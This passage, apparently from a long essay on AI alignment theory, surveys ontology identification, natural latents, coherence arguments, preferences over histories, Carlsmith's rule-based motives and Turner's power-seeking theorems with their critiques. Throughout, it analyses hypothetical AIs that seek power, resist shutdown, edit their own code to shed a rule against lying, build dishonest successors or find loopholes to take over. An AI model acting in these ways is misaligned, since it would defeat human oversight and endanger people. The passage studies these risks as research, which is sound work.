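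The match can't be perfect. Suppose the agent is in the new middle cell and steps right, which takes it to new cell 4. Under φ, the agent starts in old cell 2 or old cell 3, with a probability of about one half each, so the step takes it to old cell 3 or old cell 4. Translating back with de Blanc's ψ gives a probability of about 0.14 for new cell 3, 0.36 for new cell 4 and 0.50 for new cell 5. The correct cell gets only 0.36, and mistakes like this add to the total error.

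These mistakes are harmless for the agent's actual goal. The table shows the translated utilities for that goal and for the goal of standing in old cell 3, using the same map for both.

| New cell | Matches | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | old cells 2 and 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
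| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, as one would hope. The goal of standing in old cell 3 is ambiguous, because that cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the procedure favors cell 4, which is one step from the right end, but a programmer who had been thinking of the distance from the left would want cell 3. The programmer had no reason to specify which description mattered in the old model, so the procedure can't recover it from the two models.

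De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He meant it as a starting point for work by others.

### Light water, heavy water and chimpanzees

An example from discussions of AI alignment shows how a goal can become finer as an agent learns more. An AI sets out to make a lot of watery-looking stuff. It then learns that the hydrogen in water can be protium, whose nucleus is a single proton, or deuterium, whose nucleus also has a neutron. The hydrogen in ordinary water is almost all protium, while water made with deuterium is called heavy water. The AI's old model had only one kind of water, so it now has to decide whether it wants one kind or both.

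Different parts of the AI might favour different kinds of water, and it might waste its resources converting one into the other and back again. It might think about its values, conclude that it really likes heavy water, and then make nothing else. Or it might put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light water. If it switched to heavy water, an observer would find it hard to tell whether it had changed its goal or worked out what the old goal referred to, because it would act the same way either way. An AI that remained uncertain might avoid irreversible steps until it knew more.

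Before the discovery, the AI valued light water and heavy water equally only because it couldn't tell them apart, so its indifference to neutrons is poor evidence of what it will want once it knows about them. With the sample paperclip, too, an AI might ignore the dust because its goal leaves dust out or because its model of the world does. If the model is the reason, a better microscope could change what the AI does.

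*Ontology identification* compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value animals that have only some of those parts, such as empathy without human language. Knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains would not settle that question. The article argues that redefining a category in terms of its parts can implicitly decide such cases. An AI with a goal about "people" would face a similar decision, and human beings might be among the unclear cases.

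### Do different learners find the same concepts?

These problems would be easier if the structure of the world made some ways of grouping things more natural than others. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners, studying the same world, settle on roughly the same coarse concepts. If so, an advanced AI would probably have a concept of diamond much like the human one. Its developers could try to find that concept inside the AI and use it to define a goal. The concept might still apply after the AI changed its theory of physics, much as the concept of temperature still applied after the discovery of atoms.

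Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this kind of agreement is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". Each latent must satisfy a condition they call mediation, which means that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one observation from the other. They ask when Alice can be sure that someone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

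They prove that she can be sure if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either observation as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent, and a similar result holds when the conditions hold only approximately.

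Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any large enough chunk of the gas is enough to determine its temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another. This helps with a case that de Blanc raises, in which an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. If the agent's new model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains how the chunks are related, it must represent the temperature in some form.

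But natural latents don't always exist, and those that do may be more detailed than the everyday concept. Any cupful from a well-mixed tank shows that the tank holds water and also how much of the hydrogen is deuterium. The theorem implies that a natural latent includes everything that each observation reveals on its own, so a natural latent for the tank would include the proportion of deuterium. Alice and Bob could then agree completely about what is in the tank while only one of them cared about the deuterium.

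Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing neural networks. A trained network converts each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers measure how similar the representations in different networks are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews supporting findings that networks with different architectures, training tasks and even kinds of data can develop similar representations, and that the similarity grows with the networks' size and performance. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites a result by Jha and colleagues, who translated between the representations of different models without any matched pairs of examples.

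There is also some evidence that humans use the shared concepts too. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that dimensions shared by many vision models predict human similarity judgements, and activity in a visual area of the macaque brain, better than dimensions found in only one model. The shared dimensions are also the ones that human raters find meaningful.

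Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if their representations have not become more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were closest to each other, but not in how far apart those items were.

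The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction can remove the trend because of how it handles the best score across a network's layers, which leaves the question of overall convergence open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of overall and local similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

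Other critics doubt the larger claim that different systems' internal representations converge on one form. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems share some representations but argues that systematic differences in how they perceive the world contradict strong claims of universality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds support in recurring features and circuits for convergence in the computations that models carry out, but separates this from the stronger claim about their representations.

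Even agreement about which things are most similar would help someone trying to specify a goal, because it suggests that an AI and a person could agree on most ordinary paperclips. But a maximiser has a reason to look for whatever unusual objects score best, such as clips 20 nanometres long, and agreement about everyday pictures and sentences is weak evidence of agreement about those. The boundaries of human concepts aren't fixed either. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many cultures arrive at something like "water" without any shared schooling, but also that people have repeatedly redrawn the boundaries of high-level concepts in the history of inquiry.

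A shared concept affects what an agent values only if it is part of the agent's goal. Yudkowsky's AI could fully understand what paperclips, diamonds and people are and still have a utility function that refers to none of them.

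## A robot that only twitches: goals over whole histories

The goals of the paperclip and diamond maximisers concern what the world contains. A utility function can also depend on what happens along the way. If it can depend on every detail of the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses this fact against a common argument about AI. In that argument, a superintelligent agent would avoid any inconsistency that people could notice, so people should model it as maximising expected utility, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous. One of Shah's counterexamples is a robot that only twitches, forever. A utility function can assign 1 to the history containing exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The robot gets the highest possible score on this function, so it is a perfect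 utility maximiser, but it won't take over the world.

### A utility function for any behaviour

To build such a function, one needs only the agent's policy, the rule that determines which action it takes after each possible history. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action. Then

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the policy specifies an action after every possible history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the idea to every object in the universe. Even a stone perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

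Adding up the score step by step works only if the agent can't change how many steps it gets. For a robot that always twitches, the total is the number of twitches. Suppose the robot has enough charge for ten more steps, and can give up one twitch to fetch a battery that lasts another ten. It would twitch 10 times without the battery and 19 times with it. So a robot that maximized this total would fetch the battery, even though the utility function was meant to describe a robot that only twitches.

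There are at least two ways to avoid this. One is to reward only the exact history, and another is to make a twitch at each step count a third as much as a twitch at the step before.

| What the utility function rewards | Score for only twitching | Score for fetching the battery first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact history of ten twitches | 1 | 0 | Twitch |
| The number of twitches | 10 | 19 | Fetch the battery |
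| Twitches, with each step counting a third as much as the one before | 1.50 | 0.50 | Twitch |

Robots with these three utility functions behave identically until a battery becomes available. Only the one that counts its twitches has a reason to gather resources, including any more batteries it could find. So knowing that a robot "wants to twitch" isn't enough to tell whether it is harmless.

You therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Anyone who writes down Shah's function must already know what the agent would do in every situation, and the function only repeats that information. A useful description of a goal is much shorter than the behaviour it predicts. An observer who knows that a program is trying to win at chess can rule out many bad moves in positions she has never seen. For the twitching robot, a utility function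 adds nothing to the observation that it twitches. This fits a more modest claim in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to model it as a utility maximiser.

### Paying to go in circles

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will end up worse off by its own standards. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. After each round, the customer has the same pizza and two cents less. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent this.

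Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, points out that the example assumes the customer cares about which pizza he ends up with. Another customer might not care about pizza at all, but love making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. For him, changing the order repeatedly is a cheap and effective way to get what he wants.

The difference between the customers lies in *f*, the rule that picks out the features a goal depends on. For a whole history *h*, the formula for a coarse goal becomes

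U(h) = V(f(h))

If *f* keeps only the final pizza and the customer's remaining money, and the customer prefers more money to less, then going in circles is a mistake however he ranks the toppings. If *f* also counts the waiter's trips, going in circles may be his best option. If *f* returns the entire history, no behaviour is a mistake. Consistency therefore rules out a behaviour only once *f* has been restricted, and the restriction has to come from somewhere else.

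The theorem people usually cite here, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't provide it either. They proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms can be modelled as maximising expected utility, but they left open what the outcomes are. Shah adds that in a world without chance, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, meaning that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An observer who sees an agent choose one history over the others can always satisfy this requirement by ranking that history first.

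Shah argues only that intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed. He treats whether people will build goal-directed agents as a separate question, and he doesn't conclude that powerful AI will be harmless. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes even his narrower claim. An agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to stop going in circles, because going in circles gets it less of what it wants. Training may have a similar effect, since developers who reward a system for results will tend to select against one that wastes its time. Both points are reasonable, but they assume that some outcomes matter to the agent or its developers, and the coherence arguments were supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

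### Maurice's holiday

Decision theorists had met this problem earlier. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

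Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. He can reply, however, that there are two different ways of staying at home. His full ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after declining the mountains

This ranking is not circular, but anyone can use the same defence. The pizza customer can say that pineapple chosen over mushroom is a different outcome from pineapple chosen over onion. If every outcome includes the options the agent turned down, no outcome appears in two different choices, so no set of choices can be inconsistent. Shah's construction has the same effect because it treats every history as a separate outcome.

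Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. If declining the mountains is cowardly, and cowardice is a reason not to stay at home, then Maurice's preferences are rational. If not, both ways of staying at home are the same outcome, and his preferences really are circular.

This makes consistency depend on a theory of good reasons. The axioms were appealing partly because they seemed to apply to everyone, whatever they cared about. David Hume held that reason can't condemn a basic desire, however strange, and his followers have no obvious way to decide which differences justify a preference. Broome regards this as a problem for Hume's view, but it also means that Broome's remedy can't settle the matter for anyone who doesn't already share his view of reasons.

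The remedy is also little help in predicting what an AI will do. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would break Broome's rule, but that wouldn't change what he does, and an AI could be just as arbitrary. To predict its behaviour, people need to know which differences it responds to, whether or not those differences justify a preference.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

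Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of preferences. Some are about the state of the world after a course of action is over, usually long after, like the desire for there to be lots of paperclips eventually. Others can depend on anything, including what happens during the action, like the desire to hold one's fork in one's left hand.

Byrnes shows how much this difference can matter with two similar goals for an AI. If its goal is that humans will ultimately wind up in control, it could take power from them now and give it back much later. If its goal is that humans will remain in control, that plan would violate the goal. He sketches a paperclip maximiser that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "producing lots of paperclips" and "humans remaining in control", then combines the scores.

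An agent that cares about how the world will be in ten years has reason to gather power in the meantime, whichever future it wants. An agent that cares only about what it is doing right now has much less reason to, because power takes time to pay off. (A theorem about power-seeking points the same way, since the general tendency to seek power vanishes for goals over action histories.)

Strictly speaking, however, a goal about the past can always be restated as a goal about the future. In a discussion of the essay, Byrnes remarks that the laws of physics are reversible, so an exact microstate at midnight on 1 January 2050 corresponds to exactly one history leading up to it. Any ranking of histories up to that time is therefore also a ranking of final microstates. For example, turning over ten coins in a different order leaves them in the same arrangement, but the order affects how warm each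 coin is and how the air moves. Traces of the order remain in the particles long after anyone could detect them.

Byrnes thinks this is irrelevant in practice. A preference for telling the truth right now is fairly simple, but restated as a goal about the world in 2050, it becomes "some unfathomably complicated preference over the microscopic configuration of atoms". Nobody could realistically write down such a goal, and an agent that had it would not behave as if it were steering towards a particular future.

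The example also shows that a simple goal about an agent's own conduct can look very fine-grained when described only by how the world ends up. "Never touch the third coin" divides histories into two classes, and anyone watching can tell which class a history belongs to. The equivalent goal about final microstates also has two classes, but moving a single particle could take the world from one to the other.

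Records are a more practical way for the final state to reflect the past. Suppose an AI wants a logbook to show, at the end, that it never lied. If it can alter the logbook, it could lie and then change the entry. But if nobody can alter it, the AI has to tell the truth all along, and it is simpler to describe its goal as one about the history.

Byrnes leaves open how an AI would learn the concept of humans remaining in control, and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. One commenter complained that the proposal was too abstract to criticise, and asked him to define the concept mathematically for a toy environment. Byrnes thinks powerful AIs will have preferences about the future, and he hopes to add preferences of the other kind without removing those.

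### Motives that reject actions

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that much of AI safety could rest on motives that apply to actions. The essay is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods will produce AIs with strange goals and that powerful AIs pursuing those goals would be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts that a world optimised very hard for a slightly wrong long-term goal could be almost worthless to humans. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world, not one with perfect long-term goals.

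His main example is an agent with a rule against lying. It checks whether an action involves lying and, if so, refrains. An agent that wanted to minimise its lies would tell one lie now to prevent itself from telling five later, but an agent with the rule would not. In the same way, an AI that followed instructions would shut down when told to, even though it could then follow no further instructions.

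An AI like this could refuse to kill people because it rejects killing as an action, even if it doesn't care how the atoms in their bodies are arranged. So an AI that doesn't value human bodies for their own sake won't necessarily destroy them.

Carlsmith expects an objection based on coherence arguments. The agent acts on Monday as if it cared a great deal about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday as if it cared a great deal about not lying on Tuesday, and no single simple utility function seems to explain both. He replies that its preferences can be consistent at each moment even if its utility function changes over time. This might put the agent at a disadvantage, but he doubts that the disadvantage has to be large, since among humans, charisma and energy seem to matter much more for success than never falling for a money pump.

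Carlsmith also thinks that rules against certain actions can tolerate more error than long-term goals can. An AI needs a less accurate concept of a cat to recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs than to create the most catlike image possible. In the second task, it has a reason to exploit any flaw in the concept, as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to look for odd objects that technically count as paperclips. Following a rule against lying is more like the first task, because the agent only has to sort its options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its concept might be a slightly inhuman version of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still rule out the same lies in the situations that matter.

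### Would a capable planner keep its rules?

The comparison with photographs is weak because an AI with a long-term goal may benefit from misclassifying a lie, while a photograph of a cat doesn't benefit from being misclassified. Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and that this will put pressure on any rule that gets in the way.

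He thinks one of the two biggest problems is the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If an AI refuses to lie, it may look for a way to take power without saying anything false. If there are thousands of ways to take power, rules that block most of them won't help much.

The other is how much weight to give the rules. With too little, the AI will break them when it stands to gain enough, and with too much, it may become so cautious about breaking them that it is no longer useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that the weights will have to be finite, so someone has to get them right. Even the right weight would not be enough if the AI's concept of lying changed along with its model of the world, as the diamond maximiser's concept of carbon might.

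A rule about the present action may also give an AI little reason to preserve that rule. Suppose an AI can edit its own code today, without telling any lies, so that it will be willing to lie tomorrow. Its rule against lying doesn't forbid this, and its long-term goal may favour it. The AI might also build a second AI to lie on its behalf. After enough such choices, the AI could lose the rule but keep the long-term goal.

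Byrnes's proposal deals with part of this problem. His AI evaluates whole plans, so a plan to stop caring whether humans remain in control would score badly. He admits that this wouldn't prevent the AI from losing the concern by accident. Developers could add a rule to Carlsmith's AI against editing itself or building dishonest successors, but then the AI would have a reason to look for gaps in that rule too.

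Besides relying on an AI's motives, Carlsmith wants people to restrict what it can do, so that it has few opportunities to take over and a real risk of failing if it tries. Even an imperfect rule could then be enough to keep the AI from trying. He is thinking mainly of AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans. An AI that could easily take over in many different ways would need to find only one that its rules didn't cover.

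## A small gridworld: how the detail in a goal affects power-seeking

An AI with a gap in its rules is dangerous only if it has a reason to use the gap. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that most goals would give it one, because survival and resources help with almost anything. The AI researcher Alexander Turner formalized part of this claim mathematically. Whether his results hold, and how strong they are, depends on which details of the world a goal can refer to.

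### Shuffling the rewards

Turner and his colleagues set out the method in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the outcomes. The set of all the shuffled versions is the function's "orbit". They then count how many of these versions make a given action the best.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified scene from the video game *Pac-Man* as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

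| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six versions favour staying alive, whichever three different numbers are used. None of these four goals has to value being alive for its own sake. Pac-Man avoids the ghost because he can't get any fruit once he is dead.

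In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner explains that optimal agents "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. So "tend" refers to how many possible goals favor the action, not how often real agents take it.

He also defines power. In the notation used earlier for the vault, and leaving out some technicalities,

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − r(s)]

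where V(s) is the state's value, r(s) is its reward, and the average covers a range of reward functions. The factor in front keeps the number finite when the agent is very patient. An agent has a lot of power, in this sense, if it is well placed to get whatever it might have wanted. The definition doesn't mention other people, and Turner acknowledges that his theorems don't directly show that an agent would seek money or social influence.

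### Two squares against three

Turner's gridworld has six squares. The agent starts in the middle and can stay put or follow one-way arrows. A plain square on the left leads to a square with a triangle. A plain square on the right leads to two squares, one with a circle and one with a star. The agent tries to maximize its average reward over a very long time, so only the square where it stops matters. Not counting the starting square, it can stop on two squares on the left or three on the right.

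First suppose every square can have its own reward. If going left is better under some reward function, swap the rewards of the two plain squares and swap those of the triangle and the circle. Everything the agent liked on the left is now on the right, so going right is better. This swap pairs every goal that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least half of the shuffled goals favour going right.

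If all five rewards are different, a direct count puts the highest one on the right in 72 of the 120 possible arrangements, or three fifths. The proof guarantees only half because it counts only whole copies of the two left squares, and the three right squares have room for just one. Any given square on the left is as likely as any given square on the right to have the higher reward, so going right has the advantage only because that first move leads to three destinations instead of two.

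Real reward functions rarely have this much freedom. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a program that plays football gets them for touchdowns. In a world with a trillion states, nobody could give each state its own reward. Turner therefore lets the reward depend on features, as in the formula for a coarse goal. Suppose it depends only on the shape under the agent:

R = *a* on the triangle, *b* on the circle, *c* on the star, and 0 on a plain square

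Shuffling now means rearranging *a*, *b* and *c*. If they are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the triangle gets the 3 in two of the six arrangements, and the circle or the star gets it in the other four. The guarantee rises from a half to two thirds. (If all three numbers are negative, the agent prefers a plain square. Each side has one, so the two directions tie, and the guarantee counts going right as optimal.)

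The goal about shapes is coarser than the goal that could value every square differently, but it gives a stronger guarantee. Ignoring the plain squares reduces the left side's destinations from two to one, and the right side's from three to two.

### Features that remove the tendency

A different choice of features can leave no guarantee. Suppose the reward is R = *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are the agent's coordinates. On a new map, going left takes the agent to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right takes it to (1, 0) and then (1, 1).

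| *a* | *b* | Highest reward on the left | Highest reward on the right | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Right |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | Left |
| −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | Left |

Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change the best move in any of these cases. An agent that dislikes high coordinates goes left, and so does every shuffled version of it. The theorem requires a result that holds for every goal's orbit, so it doesn't guarantee anything here.

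Coordinates don't always cause this trouble. On another of Turner's maps, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and squares beyond it. If going up is best, swapping *a* and *b* makes going right best, so at least half of the shuffled goals favour right. Turner's condition for avoiding the trouble is that swapping features has the same effect as swapping places. Swapping two places and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features first and then swapping them.

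A description can also be so coarse that the tendency disappears. Suppose an agent could end up in any of 1,000 outcomes if it survives, but only one if it dies. If each outcome can have its own reward, then shuffling the rewards produces 1,000 goals that favour survival for each one that favours death. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are just two rewards to shuffle, which gives one goal that favours survival and one that favours death. The ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 1:1, even though the environment is the same, because the description treats all the ways of being alive as one outcome.

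So there is no general rule that coarser goals favour power more, or less. It depends on which outcomes the description merges.

Turner also considers the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the player's resources at the end of the game. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent gathers as much of that resource as it can. If all the weights are negative, the agent throws its resources away and doesn't care whether it loses. One reader objected that an agent with a huge stockpile to get rid of would want to cripple its opponent first to prevent interference. Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent and the small stock a player normally starts with. Whether a given goal favours seeking power can therefore depend on the agent's starting position.

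### Actions, observations and states

The largest differences appear when Turner changes whether a goal is about the agent's actions, its observations, or the state it ends up in. In one of his examples, an agent sees an image of four black or white pixels and chooses one to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", which means its later choices no longer affect the image.

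| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | None |
| Observations only | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | Strong |
| The final state | 1 | 16 | Moderate |

(Turner counts all 16 possible final images. Strictly, an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step can reach only eight of them by the end.)

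If the goal can depend on actions, dying and surviving are perfectly symmetric, because each sequence of choices after dying has a partner after surviving. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns any goal that favours one first move into a goal that favours the other. A robot whose only goal is to twitch has a goal that depends on its actions, and arbitrary goals of that type produce behaviour that looks like random twitching.

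If the goal can depend only on observations, the symmetry breaks. The dead agent's 4⁴⁹ sequences of futile choices all produce the same observations, so they count as a single outcome. A living agent can produce about 3 × 10²⁹ different image sequences. A goal that favours dying has to give the dead sequence more utility than every one of these, and swapping its utility with that of any living sequence gives a goal that favours survival.

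If the reward depends on states and the agent maximizes average reward over a very long time, only the final state matters. The number of possible image sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the number of final images stays the same. Many sequences end in the same state, so survival keeps only a modest advantage.

Leaving actions out of the goal therefore creates a strong tendency to survive, and then leaving out everything but the final state weakens it. Both changes make the goal coarser, but they have opposite effects because ignoring actions mostly merges outcomes where the agent dies, while ignoring earlier images merges outcomes where it survives.

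Adding the agent's actions to a realistic goal would not solve the problem of power-seeking, because the symmetry holds only across all possible goals of this kind. Many of them ignore the actions completely. For example, a paperclip maximiser whose utility function includes its actions but gives them no weight would still maximise paperclips.

### Does the result depend on how someone describes the states?

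In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a simple change to the map can reverse the result. In the example he takes from Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down, enter a small room on the left or enter a larger room on the right. It can stop for good in four places, one of which is shutdown. For an agent that maximises its average reward, the original theorem guarantees that avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the shuffled reward functions. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises this guaranteed share to three quarters.

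Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of each room, the theorem now implies that most shuffled goals favour going there.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. They might say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states doesn't settle what an agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number. Or they might accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. In that case, developers could easily keep an AI out of trouble by telling it about Dreamland.

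Turner's work on features is a partial answer. If a goal doesn't distinguish one sheep from another, then all of Dreamland counts as one outcome, no matter how many states it is divided into. But anyone who defends the theorem this way has to explain why the agent's goal would ignore differences between sheep but not between the things in the rooms. That requires a claim about the agent's goal, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

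Another critic made a similar objection by imagining an environment with a log that records every action the agent chooses but has no other effect. The state now includes the log, so each action leads to equally many possible states, and the tendency to seek power disappears for arbitrary goals over those states. It seems odd that adding such a log could remove this tendency.

Turner agreed about the mathematics but replied that the goals people want to give an AI have more structure, and that few would depend on such a log. He also thought an ordinary security camera would not have the same effect, because a destroyed agent can't influence what the camera records. The critic answered that if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the world can already contain such a log. Byrnes makes the same observation about exact microstates.

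If the critic is right, and an agent's choices still leave some physical trace after it has lost control of everything else, then an arbitrary goal over exact microstates gives the agent no general reason to survive. The usual argument for power-seeking would then work only for goals that ignore most microscopic detail. People who worry about paperclip maximisers do have such goals in mind, but they have to argue separately that agents will have them.

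### From a count to a probability

Even with an agreed description of the world, counting goals doesn't show how likely each one is. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these actions would make some other action than helping her the best choice, but that doesn't mean an agent with even moderate morals is likely to harm her. Developers don't shuffle rewards, so the count matters only if training can go wrong in a way that resembles a shuffle.

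One way to turn the count into a probability is to assume that simpler goals are more likely. A participant in a discussion of the theorems suggested that the result would still hold under this assumption, because each goal that doesn't favour power has, say, *N* shuffled versions that do, and describing a goal plus a shuffle takes only a little longer than describing the goal alone.

Another participant pointed out the mistake. It takes about log₂ *N* bits to specify one of *N* shuffles, and under the usual rule each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Each shuffled goal is therefore about *N* times less likely than the original, and all *N* together are no more likely than the original alone. Describing the environment and the search for the right shuffles takes further bits, which makes the shuffled goals even less likely. Counting them therefore can't show that simple goals are dangerous,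 though simple goals may still be. The first participant withdrew the argument.

Turner has suggested another reason to expect simple goals to favour power. Most rewards that people write give points for something the agent can do repeatedly, and the agent has to survive to keep collecting them. This argument is plausible, but it relies on what designers are likely to choose rather than on shuffling.

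Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead assumes complete ignorance about an agent's desires and treats them as chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality still biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. According to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that this last bias supports disempowering humanity, because doing so could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

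In an online discussion, Gallow added that he didn't know which bias would dominate in a particular decision. He defended his way of assigning probabilities to desires as the most natural one he could find, and invited anyone who objected to propose a better one.

Tarsney looks for results that hold for every probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions, so he doesn't have to choose one distribution. First, the distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that shuffling a function's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is. Second, it must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. Third, it must give zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally, since such an agent has no goal.

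Some results do hold for all these distributions. If one situation allows an agent everything that another allows and something extra besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A simplified version of Tarsney's proof shows why this matters. There are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have one of two kinds of power:

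- It can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- It can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

Suppose the agent is easy to please and assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it raises the probability of a good one. If the agent is instead hard to please and assigns a utility of 1 to a single outcome, its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the good one.

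Shuffling the utilities leaves the number of good outcomes unchanged, so it doesn't turn an easily pleased agent into one that is hard to please. We therefore can't predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing what kind of utility function it is likely to have. The exception for near-absolute power still applies, because an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome could both avoid the worst outcomes and secure the best.

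Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of a superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs much more than an incentive to seek power. He would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would want power enough to accept the harm done in getting it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version.

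An agent's other goals can restrain it, as Thorstad's restrain him, but only if some of them concern the people it could harm. An AI with a hundred terminal goals, none of which concerns people, could find power useful for every one of them and have no reason to avoid harming anyone.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

The original theorems concern optimal policies, which always get the most reward possible. No real-world AI does this, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property called "retargetability". A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

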